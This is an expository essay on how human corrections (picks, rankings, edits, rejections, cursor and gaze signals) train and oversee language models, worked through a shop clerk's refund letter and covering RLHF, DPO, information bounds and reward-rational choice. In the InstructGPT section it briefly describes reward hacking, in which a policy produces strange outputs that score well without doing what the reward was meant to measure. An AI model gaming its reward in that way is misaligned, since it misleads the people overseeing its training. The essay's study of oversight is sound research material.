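# Human feedback signals for correcting AI outputs, and whether low-bandwidth corrections can guide oversight

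## What counts as a correction, and who makes it

A correction, in the wide sense used in research on human feedback, is any human signal that an output should have been different. People correct a language model when they rewrite its sentences, choose between its drafts or turn down its suggestions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes data on people's preferences as a proxy signal, which developers train on because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an output. The same data matters for oversight, since a person who cannot check everything a capable system does might still steer it through many small corrections.

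Suppose a clerk at an online shop has a model draft a letter refusing a customer's refund. The draft has two faults. Its tone is stiff, and it gives the customer 14 days to appeal where the shop's rules allow 30. If the program offers four drafts, the clerk can pick one, probably the one that sounds kindest. She can rank all four, which takes longer and makes her choose between letters she would never send. She can edit a sentence, turning "we are unable to entertain your request" into "I'm sorry, but we can't refund this order", or changing 14 to 30. She can mark the deadline sentence as wrong and leave the rewriting to the model, or press accept or reject on the whole letter. Other signals she gives off without trying. Her eyes stay on the deadline for four seconds because the number looks odd, or her cursor rests on that line while she looks up the rule. (It may also rest there while she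 answers the phone, and the log would look the same.)

Anyone who reads the letter can tell that it is stiff, but noticing that the deadline is wrong requires knowing the appeal rule or looking it up. A clerk in a hurry may not know the rule or check it.

Some of these signals are low-bandwidth, meaning that each one carries little information. When the clerk presses reject, she sends back only that choice, though she may have read the whole letter. A phone notification with the letter's first line and two buttons would also limit what she sees.

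### From one corrected letter to a trained model

The clerk's edit corrects the deadline in this letter but doesn't change the model, so tomorrow's draft may offer 14 days again. If the developer keeps a record of the edit, that record can also help train the model that writes the next letter.

Training usually starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same request, with one labelled as better. An edit easily becomes such a pair. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a software tool for studying different kinds of feedback, treats the corrected version as the preferred output and the original as the rejected one. Picking the best of four drafts gives three pairs, the winner against each of the others. Ranking all four gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

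Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs to change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs, receives scores and is adjusted to score higher. The model is called the policy when it is treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the policy then learned to earn high predicted scores. Reinforcement learning can need scores for thousands of hours of behaviour, which is more than people can watch, so the reward model supplied them instead. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions,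 and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

The reward model gives each output a number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the draft and the edited letter have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will prefer each half the time. If the edited letter scores one point higher, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

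Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers. The result was InstructGPT, and the recipe had three steps:

1. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answer of a pair they would prefer.
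3. On 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the policy towards answers with high scores.

The last step penalizes the policy for drifting from the model produced in the first step. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce strange outputs that score well but that no labeler would have chosen. This is one form of reward hacking, which means doing well on the measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

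Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the human feedback used to train these models was noisy. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy. The pairs from a single ranking also overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass, so six pairs from one ranking provide less information than six separate comparisons.

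Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. RLHF looks for the policy π that earns the most reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, normally the model after the first step above. Write λ for the price of moving away (the paper uses β). The best policy then has an exact form: take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r/λ), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

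r(output) = λ · log[π(output) / π_ref(output)] + a term that depends only on the request

Computing the last term would require summing over every possible output, but the term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request. The policy itself then supplies the remaining score, which is how much more probable it makes an output than the reference model did. DPO trains the policy to give the preferred letter a higher score than the rejected one, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, DPO did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

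Neither method can recover information that the pair leaves out. If the clerk makes the letter's tone warmer but overlooks the incorrect 14-day deadline, the developer gets a pair in which the warmer letter is preferred. Both versions offer 14 days, so the comparison gives no evidence that the deadline is wrong. The pair also doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the model has to learn from many other pairs that tone made the difference.

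### Feedback on purpose and by accident

Researchers divide human feedback into explicit and implicit. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish them by purpose. People give explicit feedback, such as a rating, deliberately, while implicit feedback is a side effect of actions done for another reason. They consider explicit feedback the easiest to learn from, but implicit feedback often far more plentiful.

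*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs up or down. Asking for feedback more often can disrupt the conversation, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out. That paper looks for feedback in logs of ordinary conversations instead. In the clerk's case, that feedback could be a follow-up message telling the model that the appeal period is 30 days.

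A person's purpose also affects how a developer should interpret the signal. Someone who knows she is teaching may exaggerate, or choose an example because it is instructive. Someone who edits a letter to send it fixes only what keeps her from sending it. Kaufmann and colleagues call this second attitude literal intent. They also report Milli and Dragan's finding that a learner that assumes literal intent can infer preferences better even when the person was trying to teach, which complicates the advice to model people's intent correctly.

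*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback more finely, along nine dimensions. Three of them distinguish most of the clerk's signals from one another. Intent is whether the person evaluates the output, instructs the system, describes something about the task, or intends nothing. Relation is whether the signal concerns one output or compares it with another. The choice set is the options the person could have chosen from. The table applies these three dimensions to the letter example and includes a column for Kaufmann and colleagues' test of purpose.

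| Signal | Intent | Relation | Choice set | Meant as feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one of four drafts | evaluate | compares drafts | 4 drafts | depends on why she picks |
| Ranking four drafts | evaluate | compares drafts | 24 orders | yes |
| Editing a sentence | instruct | compares new text with old | practically unlimited | usually not |
| Marking a passage | evaluate | one passage | any stretch of the letter | yes |
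| Accept or reject | evaluate | one letter | 2 buttons | depends on why she presses |
| A long look | none | one passage | continuous | no |
| A resting cursor | none | one passage | continuous | no |

The last column is the least settled. A ranking of four letters is almost certainly feedback, because no clerk would rank them just to send one. Pressing accept is harder to classify, because the clerk may want to praise the draft or only to get it out of the way. Metz and colleagues would count the button as explicit in both cases, because they classify feedback by how directly a system can use it. A button press needs no interpretation, whereas a gesture or a sentence needs a statistical model to turn it into a score. They therefore tend to classify natural language as implicit feedback, while Kaufmann and colleagues list it as explicit. For someone correcting her own work, purpose is the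 better test because it distinguishes identical clicks that mean different things.

Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that a system requests. A user who volunteers a thumbs down probably feels strongly, so developers should interpret it differently from feedback the system requested. The distinction also matters when a user gives no feedback. When the clerk edits the greeting and leaves the deadline alone, she may not have checked the deadline, so a developer who treats it as approved could be wrong.

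### The corrector and the overseer

The clerk is a corrector because she changes, picks or rejects an output to get her own task done. An overseer judges whether an output is acceptable by some standard, whether or not they need it themselves. In the shop, the overseer might be a supervisor who checks outgoing letters against the appeal rules. The supervisor's all-things-considered verdict on a letter is an evaluative judgement. One person can fill both roles, as when a clerk checks her own draft against the rules.

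In the best-known work on training from preferences, the people giving feedback were more like supervisors than the clerk is. Christiano and colleagues call the person who compares clips a "human overseer". Their contractors judged clips using a description of one or two sentences for each task, and had no personal need for the result, such as a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers worked mostly on prompts written by OpenAI's customers, with instructions to infer what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a prompt may differ from what its writer intended. They also report that labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The standard therefore came from the instructions, and the researchers could change it between stages. The clerk is not given a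 standard in this way, and her edits record what she needed from the letter she has to send.

The success of InstructGPT, then, doesn't show that training on a clerk's clicks and edits will work as well. That depends partly on how much information each signal carries. An edit that changes 14 to 30 shows that the deadline was wrong, whereas a rejected letter could have had the wrong tone or the wrong deadline. It also depends on whether training on such signals makes the next letter better for the customer as well as the clerk. Even if the letters do improve, the supervisor may want to stop reading them and rely on the clerks' corrections, which is safe only if those corrections can substitute for the supervisor's own judgement.

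## How much information a correction can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each further bit halves the number of options left, so three bits single out one option from eight. When some answers are more likely than others, the likely ones carry less: an answer with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. Entropy, written H, averages this over all the possible answers, weighting each by its probability:

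H = sum of p · log2(1/p)

If the clerk accepts half of the model's letters, each decision carries one bit of information. If she accepts 97% of them, the average drops to 0.19 bits. An acceptance then carries only 0.04 bits because it is expected, while a rejection carries about 5 bits. More than three quarters of the information therefore comes from the 3% of letters she rejects.

The table gives the maximum information each signal can carry, which is its entropy when all options are equally likely. The last column shows how much lower this figure is when the clerk is predictable in a particular way.

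| Signal | Options | Ceiling | If the clerk is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits if she accepts 97% |
| Picking one of four drafts | 4 | 2 bits | 1.4 bits if she takes the first draft 70% of the time |
| Ranking four drafts | 24 orders | 4.6 bits | 2.6 bits if one draft is obviously the worst |
| Marking a passage in 200 words | 20,100 stretches | 14.3 bits | 3.6 bits if she always marks one of 12 sentences |
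| Replacing one word in 200 | 2 million | 20.9 bits | 6.3 bits if only 80 replacements are plausible |

Replacing a word takes 7.6 bits to choose one of 200 positions and another 13.3 to choose the new word from a vocabulary of 10,000. But hardly any of those two million possible edits would produce a letter that someone might send. If the clerk changes the number in "you have 14 days to appeal", the new word will almost certainly be another number, and probably one of a handful.

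A ranking also carries less information than its number of pairwise comparisons suggests. Ranking four drafts gives six pairs, which could carry six bits if they were independent. But if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers to the six comparisons fit some order, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine drafts gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, which helps explain the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw.

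The useful measure of a cursor trace or a recording of eye movements is how accurately a model can predict someone's preference from it. These recordings have very high entropy, but much of it comes from hand tremor and the layout of the screen, so counting the options doesn't help.

When a clerk picks one of four drafts, the pick can reveal at most two bits about the clerk's standard, whatever that standard is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, proves this for drafts that the model wrote without any information about the standard. Anyone who has the four drafts can work out which text the clerk chose from its number, 1 to 4, so the chosen text can't reveal more about the standard than the number does. A number with four possible values has an entropy of at most two bits. With eight candidates, the limit is three bits. If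 the clerk also scored every draft, the scores would add information that this limit doesn't cover.

The same paper points out that a few bits can still improve quality a lot. If exactly one of the four drafts has the right deadline, a clerk who checks the deadlines and picks that draft provides only two bits of information, but raises the chance of a correct letter from 25% to 100%.

### What a pick does to the letters that go out

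When the clerk always sends the best of four drafts, the shop's letters differ from the model's raw drafts even though nobody has trained the model. She and the model together form a new policy. Researchers measure the distance between two policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take letters from the new policy, work out how many times more probable the new policy makes each one than the old policy did, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that picking the best of n drafts shifts the policy by at most

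ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For four drafts this comes to 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, which is less than half of what the pick itself can carry.

We can derive the formula by ranking every letter the model might write from worst to best and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a letter at 0.8 beats 80% of the others. A single draft is equally likely to land at any position. The best of n drafts is n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draft to land at position u, so it tends to land near the top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio for the best of n drafts, which is ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n.

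The other 1.08 bits of the pick concern the drafts that lost. By picking draft 3, the clerk also shows that drafts 1, 2 and 4 are worse, and nobody can recover that from the letter she sends. A developer who trains only on the letters that clerks send discards more than half of the information in each pick. Preference pairs keep that information because they include the losing drafts.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They used a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. Sending the good output every time only doubles its probability, so the shift can never exceed one bit, however many samples someone draws, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. With four samples, the true shift is 0.66 bits, while the formula gives 0.92. The formula is accurate when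 the model rarely writes the same text twice, as with letters of 200 words. However, two letters that differ by a comma count as different texts, so some of the 0.92 bits may reflect differences in wording that nobody cares about.

The same paper shows that the best of n drafts beats a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If there are no ties, a fresh draft compared with four others has a one in five chance of being the best of the five, so picking from four wins at most 80% of the time. Picking from 99 wins at most 99% of the time, with a shift of about 5.2 bits.

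In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the essayist Gwern estimates how many bits of information his choices contributed to one illustration he made with Midjourney, an image generator. Five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four samples contributed under 20 bits, and a prompt of about eight words contributed under 20 more, since English is predictable. With a style reference, some retouching and the ratings that had tuned the generator to his taste, the total stays below 65 bits. Gwern regards every figure as an upper bound because his choices were partly predictable, but his figure for the ratings is hard to defend even as a rough bound. He counts about 9,000 ratings as log2(9,000), or about 13 bits, which is the information in picking one item out of 9,000. If each rating was a choice between two images, the ratings could carry up to about 9,000 bits.

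The essay is more convincing when it explains how choices waste information. Many of the rejected images had mangled hands or missed the point of the prompt. Anybody would have rejected them, so rejecting them gave the generator no information about Gwern's own preferences. He estimates that a perfect generator could reach his image in fewer than 30 rounds of best-of-four choices. A clerk choosing among four drafts has the same problem when three of them address the customer by the wrong name. Her choice is easy to predict, so it carries almost no information about the tone or deadline she wants.

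### Treating every signal as a choice

Counting options gives a ceiling, but a developer also needs a rule for inferring what the clerk wants from what she did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one rule for all kinds of signal. It requires the person's choice set and a grounding, which assigns to each option the outcome that it stands for. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

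P(c) = exp(β · r(outcome of c)) / sum of exp(β · r(outcome of c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set

Here r, the reward, is how much the person values an outcome, and β, the rationality parameter, is how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Because β and r appear only as a product, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β can be interpreted only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

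Jeon and colleagues justify this formula using satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that the clerk's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing else about her. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

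*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The clerk picks the best of four drafts, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If all the drafts are equally good, it is 1/4 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/24, which matches the count of 24 possible orders.

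An edit is harder to interpret than a comparison because nobody sees the options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a person's change to what a robot was doing, and both apply to the clerk's letter. On the narrow reading, the clerk chose between the old letter and the new one, so her edit is an ordinary comparison. On the wide reading, she chose her edit from all the edits she could have made. The wide reading gets far more information from the same edit because every change she didn't make counts as a rejected option. But a deadline she left alone then counts as one she wanted, even if she never checked it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can make the inference worse.

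Switching a system off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. If a clerk stops a program after it has sent three refusal letters from a batch of 50, she has chosen three letters over all 50. The system can infer that she considered sending the remaining 47 worse than sending none of them, but not why.

A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice, can also carry information. If a clerk rejects a letter instead of editing it, that suggests she thought a quick edit wouldn't fix it. But this inference depends on another guess about her options, since she may have rejected the letter only because she had no time to type.

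### What one noisy comparison is worth

The formula lets a developer calculate how much a signal is expected to narrow down what the clerk wants. This information gain is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the developer's beliefs before the signal minus their average entropy after it.

Suppose that the clerk prefers either warm letters or short ones, and that the developer considers both equally likely. That is one bit of uncertainty. She compares a warm draft with a short one, and her choice matches her real preference 73% of the time, the rate for a one-point lead at β = 1. If she picks the warm draft, the developer's belief that she prefers warmth rises from 50% to 73%. The entropy of a 73/27 split is 0.84 bits, so the comparison has removed only 0.16 bits. In general,

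information gain = 1 − H(accuracy)

where H(accuracy) is the entropy of an answer that is right with that probability and otherwise wrong. The gain is 0.71 bits at 95% accuracy and 0.03 at 60%.

The formula gives a rough estimate for the labelers who trained InstructGPT, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their accuracy has to be worked out from that rate, because two people also agree when they are both wrong. If every comparison had one right answer and the labelers made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. One comparison would then give about 0.36 bits. Some of the disagreement, though, presumably came from real differences in taste, on comparisons with no single right answer.

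One assumption behind the formula 1 − H(accuracy) is that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the developer is already 97% sure that the clerk prefers warmth, a perfectly accurate answer gives only 0.19 bits on average, and an answer with 84% accuracy gives about 0.05.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer is as likely to accept a faulty output as to reject a good one, which is often false for accept buttons. Suppose a clerk accepts 99% of good letters and 70% of faulty ones, and half of the letters are faulty. Her overall accuracy is about 65%, for which the formula gives 0.06 bits. The true figure is 0.14 bits, and nearly all of that information comes from her rejections. A letter she rejects is 97% likely to be faulty, while her acceptance raises the probability that a letter is good only from 50% to 59%.

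Information also costs time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues trained a program to sort words into positive and negative, using simulated annotators built from crowdsourced ratings, and they separately timed real people on the same kinds of question. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds and carries at most one bit. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds, for at most three bits. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones end took 17.3 seconds. (They put the ranking at about 4.3 bits, but their own formula, log2 of 120 possible answers, gives 6.9.)

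To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. At the average time for each, that is about 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of picking or 55 of ranking. Ranking took the fewest questions, but picking was slightly quicker overall. The result might be different for letters, because reading takes up most of the time and a clerk who has read four drafts can rank them with little extra effort.

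### Demonstrations, comparisons and a wrong β

The clerk could also write the whole letter herself, which researchers call a demonstration. A demonstration may not always carry more information than a comparison, even though she could have written any letter at all. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a program had to learn how much a simulated person valued each of three colours on a grid from the routes that the person drew or preferred. At every step, the program could request whichever kind of signal would narrow the possibilities most. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the program knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. However, the simulated person never made a mistake.

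In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied β and found that demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when β was high, but less when β was low, even when the simulated person was equally reliable at both. They attribute this to the size of the choice set. Someone who chooses almost at random from all possible demonstrations will usually pick one that reveals little. A comparison has only two options, and the learner can select them so that either answer is informative. For example, a tired clerk asked to write a document from scratch may paste in last year's template, which reveals little about what she wants now. If she instead chooses between two drafts that differ only in the deadline, even a careless choice gives some evidence of which deadline she prefers.

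A learner also has to assume a value for β. In simulations with unreliable people, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. A learner that assumes a high β treats every mistake as a considered judgement. Suppose the clerk slips and picks a letter that is one point worse by her own standard, and the learner is weighing her true preference against its exact opposite. The slip shifts the odds against the truth by a factor of 2.7 if the learner assumes β = 1, and by a factor of 148 if it assumes β = 5.

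The paper's proof that a low estimate does no harm when the person is perfectly rational has a flaw. It relies on the true reward remaining a best fit for her choices, which isn't the case in general. At any ordinary value of β, a reward function that puts a wider gap between the chosen and rejected options makes the same choice more probable, so it fits better than the true one. The proof misses this because it leaves out the sum in the denominator of the choice formula. The advice to err on the low side therefore depends mainly on the simulations and the argument about overconfidence, which are sound within their limits.

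To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues told seven people which preference to act on and measured how reliably they did so. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five preferences. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using controls that slipped. Fitting β to each kind of signal improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already made almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner could also choose which kind of signal to ask for. A grid experiment with seven people can't establish β for clerks working on letters, but a shop could run the same test by giving clerks a rule and asking them to pick drafts by it.

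In further simulations, fitting β, a single number for how reliable a person's choices are, helped when people cared too much about the near future or the most intense moments. It didn't help when people were too optimistic about what would happen next, because their choices were wrong in a consistent direction, which β can't represent.

### If people could compare anything with anything

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, report a result that seems to favour comparisons over edits. Machine teaching studies how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples so that a learner finds it quickly. In their setting, each outcome has a list of features, and its value is a weighted sum of those features. For the letter, the features might be warmth, length and the number of days to appeal. The learner doesn't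 know the weights. If the teacher prefers A to B, the learner can rule out all weights that would score B higher. The smaller the range of weights that remains, the more the learner knows.

The paper proves that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller set than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A correction here is an improved version of something the system did, so both versions share a starting point, which for the clerk is the same customer's request. Every correction is therefore a comparison, and the possible comparisons include all the corrections and others besides. The paper assumes that at least one of the others rules out something new, so comparisons must leave a smaller set.

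This makes the result nearly true by definition. The extra comparisons are also unusual, since the clerk would have to judge whether a kind refusal to one customer is better than a curt refund to another. Language model training rarely uses such judgements, because both outputs in a preference pair usually answer the same request. Ordinary preference pairs are therefore restricted in the same way as corrections in the theorem, and lose their advantage over edits.

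The ranking also depends on how much feedback there is. When Larian and colleagues allowed between one and 20 randomly drawn queries on a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest set at every number of queries. Comparisons left a much larger set at first and came close to demonstrations only after about 15 queries. The gains from corrections and emergency stops levelled off early because repeated ones tended to rule out the same things.

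Under the theorem, the teacher can compare any two possible outcomes, but in practice somebody has to find pairs that differ in a way that matters. In one of the paper's test worlds, an agent must cross a grid without touching lava. Two routes drawn at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons were wasted. Emergency stops, which rank last in the theory, did better than comparisons here because people press stop just before the lava. When an algorithm chose the queries instead, comparisons brought the error close to zero. That algorithm relied on a teacher who knew the true reward and how each training world worked, knowledge that a developer studying the clerk lacks.

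No pair of drafts is useful for correcting the clerk's deadline, since all the drafts say 14 days. Larian and colleagues prove a similar result for environments, where even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if some of the features that matter never vary there. An edit can introduce a letter that the model would not have written, so the clerk creates the missing comparison by typing 30. A theorem about all possible pairs doesn't capture this advantage of editing.

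The last assumption is that people always answer correctly. In the proofs β is infinite, so each answer permanently rules out some possible preferences, and a single wrong answer can rule out the true one. If people are right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about 3%. A learner can avoid this problem by using a finite β, which makes preferences that conflict with an answer less probable without ruling them out, but the proofs don't cover that case and the paper leaves noisy feedback to future work.

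### Bits sent and bits about what matters

A signal can narrow the possibilities a great deal and still lead the wrong way. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) separates the two effects for a system that learns from chosen pairs. Each answer removes some of the preferences that the system thought possible. Removing half of them, by probability, counts as one bit and removing three quarters as two, and the bits add up from one answer to the next. Progress is the change in how closely the remaining preferences agree with the true one on average, and it follows a simple rule:

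progress = (2^bits − 1) · aim

Aim is the average agreement before the answer minus the average agreement of the preferences the answer removes. If the removed preferences were worse than average, aim is positive and the system moves towards the truth. If they were better, aim is negative, and an answer with more bits does more harm.

A correction often carries almost no information about what someone else cares about. Suppose 5% of the shop's letters have the wrong deadline. A supervisor who knows only this has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether a given letter's deadline is right. The clerk rewrites the greeting, and her edit carries perhaps 20 bits about how she likes to address customers. If greetings are unrelated to deadlines, the edit leaves the supervisor's uncertainty unchanged. A yes-or-no answer to "is the deadline right?" from someone who looked up the rule would carry only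 0.29 bits on average, all about the deadline.

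## How a corrector's intent differs from an overseer's judgement

Suppose the clerk softens two sentences of the refund letter and sends it without changing the 14-day deadline. A supervisor who knows the appeal rule would probably agree that her version is better than the draft, but would not let either version go to a customer.

The clerk's edit looks the same whether she skipped the deadline, read it and believed that 14 was right, or knew it was wrong and left it because another department handles appeals.

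### Better than the draft, or good enough

Adding ten points to every letter's score leaves every choice predicted by the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show where "acceptable" begins.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that the missing constant can change what a system ought to do in tasks that can end early. If a program can either keep sending a customer reminders or stop, and each reminder is worth +1, it should continue for as long as possible. Subtracting two points from every reminder makes each worth −1, so the program should stop at once. Someone who only compares one reminder with another would make the same choices in both cases.

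A "reject all" button can supply the missing zero point. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give rejection a score of zero, so that the probability of picking draft i becomes

P(draft i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + sum of exp(R_j) over all the drafts)

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejection, since exp(0) = 1. People would pick a draft with a positive score more often than they would reject everything, and Rho and Lee treat such a draft as good enough. They let this threshold vary with the request, because people tolerate more in a creative piece than in a factual answer. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, picking the best of 32 samples let through more than twice as many unacceptable outputs as taking a single sample. Adding the threshold cut these failures by 70%.

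The formula becomes less believable as the number of drafts grows. Suppose every draft scores −1, so people would reject it 73% of the time on its own. The formula predicts that people would reject all the drafts only 40% of the time if there were four, and only 8% of the time if there were 32, because each draft has an independent chance of being overrated. But a clerk who knows the appeal rule would reject all 32 if they all gave the same wrong deadline. Rho and Lee acknowledge that drafts with related faults need a richer model of error.

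In the refund case, the clerk sent her letter, so it met her own standard. A reject button would show more precisely what that standard is, but the supervisor's standard could still be higher.

### Praise depends on what came before

If a correction compares an output with what the person is used to seeing, the same output can get different feedback as the model changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the bad dog walked through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

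After each step, the workers moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (+50). For the same first step of the third round, they on average rewarded dogs that had been bad (+9.8) but punished those that had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8). Individual answers varied widely, and only the average for bad dogs differed reliably from the other two.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

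advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner usually does

Suppose a supervisor would give a letter five points out of ten. If the model usually writes two-point letters, the advantage is +3, and if it usually writes eight-point letters, the advantage is −3. The letter's value is the same in both cases, and so is whether it meets the shop's rules. But the advantage function doesn't completely fit the dog experiment. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, the advantage is zero, yet the workers gave −18.3. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

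The paper's algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. One of the researchers used it to teach a small robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. An older method, TAMER, treats each signal as a sample of a fixed score, so a small reward can make the rewarded action less likely. In one demonstration, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because the small reward had lowered the score for staying still below the score for moving.

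Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn inferior behaviour from three types of feedback, including feedback based on advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

The workers in the dog experiment had no use of their own for the dog's walk and judged it by a standard the researchers gave them. In that respect they were overseers. A supervisor who rates letters by general impression may therefore drift in the same way. A question about a written rule, such as "does this letter allow 30 days?", should leave less room for drift.

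### What an untouched passage means

Trainers also tend to give less feedback as learning goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the learner may need less correction by then, or the trainer may be tired. A log of the clerk's edits is ambiguous in the same way, since fewer edits could mean that the letters have improved or that the clerk is tired.

Even careful professional editors can leave a text unedited for opposite reasons. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert edits, let its 25 editors skip a text if it needed no changes or if it needed too many. A developer who counted every skipped text as approved would put some of the worst outputs among the best.

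How likely a deadline is to be right when the clerk leaves it alone depends partly on how often she checks. Suppose 5% of drafts have the wrong deadline, and she checks one deadline in five and fixes every error she finds. When she leaves a deadline alone, the chance that it is wrong falls only from 5% to about 4%. If she checked every deadline, it would fall to zero. A developer who sees only her edits can't tell which case applies without knowing the error rate or how often she checks.

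She may also notice a fault and decide that it isn't worth fixing. For example, she may leave an awkward phrase in the letter because it would take a minute to rewrite, even though she would mark it as bad if someone asked. So while an edit shows that she thought the improvement was worth the typing, the lack of an edit shows at most that she thought it wasn't.

### Correcting in order to teach

If the clerk knows that the model learns from her edits, the parts she leaves unchanged might be more informative. A good teacher would point out an important fault, so a learner that expects teaching could take an untouched deadline as a strong sign that the deadline is right. This inference is a mistake if she was only trying to send the letter.

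Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied whether it is safer to assume that a person is literal or pedagogic. In their example, a robot watches a person walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person just walks to her goal. If grass is allowed, she takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, and if it isn't, she takes the pavement. A pedagogic person always takes the grass when it is allowed, to teach the robot that it is.

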